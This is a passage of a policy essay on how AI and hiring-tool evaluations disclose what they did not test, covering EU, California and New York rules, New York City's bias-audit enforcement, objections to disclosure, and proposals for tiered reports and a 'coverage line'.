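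Testing a model without safeguards can also underestimate its abilities. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages some abilities. A developer should therefore use the higher score as its estimate of the model's ability, though even that may be too low.

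### Duties in the EU, California and New York State

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they have done this. Those that do not sign it must show compliance by other means. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine these developers.

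Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must give the relevant evaluation results and describe how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities and what access and resources the internal and outside evaluators had. If no independent evaluator took part, the developer must justify this. The Code's second draft required developers to compare a model's risks with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues welcomed that clause, and the final Code kept such a comparison.

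The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice prevents the developer from picking its best examples, and the samples can reveal a test that was broken throughout. But five samples can easily miss a fault that affects only some outputs. Even a fault that affects 45 percent of outputs has a 5 percent chance of appearing in none of the five.

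These are the strongest official rules on coverage discussed here. Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, policies and other frameworks for nine kinds of disclosure. Among the six sets of national or regional regulations, only the EU's included all nine. However, the researchers used the third draft of the Code and gave each item only a yes or no. Only two of the 21 frameworks covered auditors' access and resources.

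The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. Developers publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. If a test is missing from the summary, a buyer may therefore be unable to tell whether the full report included it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not expressly require a list of what the assessments left out. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

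Two other parts of the law may expose gaps indirectly. A developer that redacts a document must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the original for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that announced "no dangerous abilities found" after its test crashed might break that rule, but it would be harder to catch a developer that never planned the test and did not mention it.

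New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, so reports published under it will probably have similar gaps. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Incident reports help readers judge coverage because they can reveal a kind of failure that no test looked for.

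The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as these deadlines approached. But it finds that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. Without a threshold, a reader can't tell whether a reported result counts as a pass.

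### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required AI audits for longer. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use software to replace or substantially assist human decisions about hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary comparing how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

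The city's rules deal with missing data more precisely than most of the AI safety standards do. The summary must give the number of people left out of the calculations because their sex, race or ethnicity was unknown. An auditor may leave a group out of the comparison if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but the summary must then include the reason, the number of people in the group and the rate at which the software selected them. For example, if 150 of 10,000 applicants belong to such a group and the software selected none of them, the auditor may decline to calculate a ratio, but the summary must still report the selection rate of zero.

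The law's list of groups does not include age or disability. Software that rejected every applicant over 50 could pass the audit even if the data were complete, and the summary would not show that nobody had checked for age bias.

Outsiders also struggle to tell which employers are breaking the law. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit summaries. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that theirs did not assist decisions enough to count. The law lets employers make that judgment themselves and does not require them to publish it, so a missing summary looks the same to an outsider in each case. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior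 much.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforces the law. The city's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Both groups reviewed the same companies, so the gap must come from how they looked and what they counted. The auditors criticised the department for relying mainly on complaints, of which it had received two, and for not getting help from the city's technology experts. Complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of violation because job applicants seldom know what software an employer used. The city's telephone helpline also misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law. These calls were a good positive control because the auditors knew each one should have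 reached the department.

The auditors' 17 cases are only potential violations, and one company may account for several. If all 17 were real, the department's check would have caught at most about 6 percent of them. If most were exempt software or missing web links, the check would look much better. Either way, the department's count was not a reliable sign that the other 31 companies were following the law.

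### Objections to disclosing gaps

Security staff worry that a list of untested areas will show attackers where to strike. If the online shop announced that nobody had tested its refund system, dishonest customers would try it first. This is a good reason to test or fix the system before the announcement, or to delay publishing details for a fixed period, but a weaker reason for permanent secrecy. Anyone can check a chatbot's safeguards in Spanish by sending it a few messages, but a buyer who doesn't know that Spanish went untested has no reason to try.

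Some details need protection, such as the exact methods that get past a safeguard. STREAM lets a developer leave these out of its report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms the relevant facts in the report. Readers then have to trust the independent body. STREAM also shows how to publish a test question with the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps removed, but with enough detail left for readers to judge how difficult it is.

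Disclosure also takes time, and evaluators often have too little. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reporting could take time away from the audit itself, especially in small organisations. McCaslin and colleagues say a few sentences are enough for many of STREAM's criteria, and supply a three-page template. Reuel and colleagues avoid much of the work by using software to collect what developers have already published.

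The time needed to fill in a field depends on what the evaluator already knows. Reporting that 40 checks timed out takes seconds, because the software has already counted them. Kaur argues that an evaluator already holds the data for every field in the template. That seems right for the number of prompts, but too optimistic for the rate at which a red team succeeds against acceptable models. Few evaluators have measured that rate, and measuring it means running the whole procedure on models already known to be acceptable. A sensible minimum would require evaluators to report everything they have counted and write "not measured" for the rest.

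Even a thorough list of caveats may go unread. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. Everyone in policy whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions. Evaluation Cards therefore open in a summary mode that replaces the names of missing fields with sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Such sentences are easy to understand but don't help a reader decide whether the omission matters. A caveat is more useful if it includes the conclusion it affects, as in "We did not test refunds, so this report gives no reason to think they are secure."

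A more selfish objection is that candour can make developers look worse than their competitors. Reed and colleagues graded three companies that were already among the most open about these tests. They left out some others whose reports contained too little to grade, so those companies avoided a published score.

Scoring rules can reduce this unfairness. Under the Audit Cards scheme, a report that states and justifies the lack of any outside review gets full marks for that feature, while one that doesn't mention outside review gets none. Reuel and colleagues describe the software behind *Evaluation Cards*, an EvalEval Coalition website with the motto "Gaps are data". The site displays undisclosed fields for every developer, so a silent company has a page of visible blanks. Legal duties go further because a company cannot gain by being the only one to stay silent. A journalist can still write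 about the one company that admitted to a failed test, so honest companies will remain at some disadvantage.

A complete report can also be mistaken for evidence of sound testing. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can satisfy STREAM even if the evaluations are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They tried to prevent empty compliance by asking for specific facts, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. But a developer can still describe a useless test accurately, or give false answers. As a warning, they cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests, which produced full sets of figures.

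Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. A reporting form does not solve this unless someone checks the entries. Regulators could pick a few at random and ask for the records behind them, or rerun part of a test. The New York Comptroller's review did something similar by repeating the city's check on the same companies. A requirement to report a detection rate from a positive control is also harder to meet with paperwork alone, because a poor test will produce a low rate unless the evaluator lies or chooses easy controls.

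The last objection is that nobody can list a danger they have not thought of. That is true, and no template solves it. Evaluators can still publish the list of risks they started from and an estimate of how many kinds of failure they have not yet seen.

Many omitted risks are well known. Legislators in New York City knew that employers sometimes discriminate by age, and Anthropic knew that chemical weapons exist. Requiring evaluators to explain every omission from a standard list would expose such gaps, though it would not help with risks that nobody foresaw.

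### Tiered disclosure and a coverage line

Several of these objections have force only if every reader gets the same document. Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of detail:

| Reader | What they would get |
|---|---|
| The public | The main result with a coverage line, and the untested areas by category |
| Buyers | The full scope statement, results for each area and measured detection rates, if necessary under a confidentiality agreement |
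| A regulator or independent body | Exact test materials, methods of getting past safeguards, and unredacted records |

The public version should state that the other versions exist and give the general subject of anything removed. Otherwise readers will again confuse a withheld result with a missing one. California's redaction rule already works roughly this way. The regulator also needs enough staff and expertise to read what it receives, which New York City's department apparently lacked.

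A *coverage line* is a short statement that must appear wherever the main result does, including in press releases and on dashboards. For the shop's scan, it could be:

> 0 findings in 110 of 180 applicable checks. Refunds and the separation of customers' data: no judgment. Detection rate: not measured.

For a model that gave no harmful responses to AdvBench, it could be:

> The model gave no harmful responses to 520 English prompts with safeguards on. This result is compatible with a harmful response rate of up to 0.57 percent on similar prompts, or higher if the tested prompts are near-duplicates.

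Each line takes a few seconds to read and would prevent the most obvious misunderstandings. Developers already have most of the numbers, and software can produce the line automatically if the scanner labels unfinished and unrun checks separately.

A company could still improve its coverage line by planning fewer checks, which in the shop's case would also remove the two areas without a judgment. Evaluators could prevent this by filing the plan with an outside body before testing begins. Kaur recommends registering the categories of harm and the decision criteria in advance for a similar reason. The field for a link to such a plan was empty for every benchmark in the Evaluation Cards collection.

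The other safeguard is to include the most serious untested area in the line, along with the number of completed checks. If the company under test decides which area that is, it has a reason to choose a harmless one. For a hiring tool, a regulator could instead require every summary to have an entry for age and disability, even if the entry is only "not tested".
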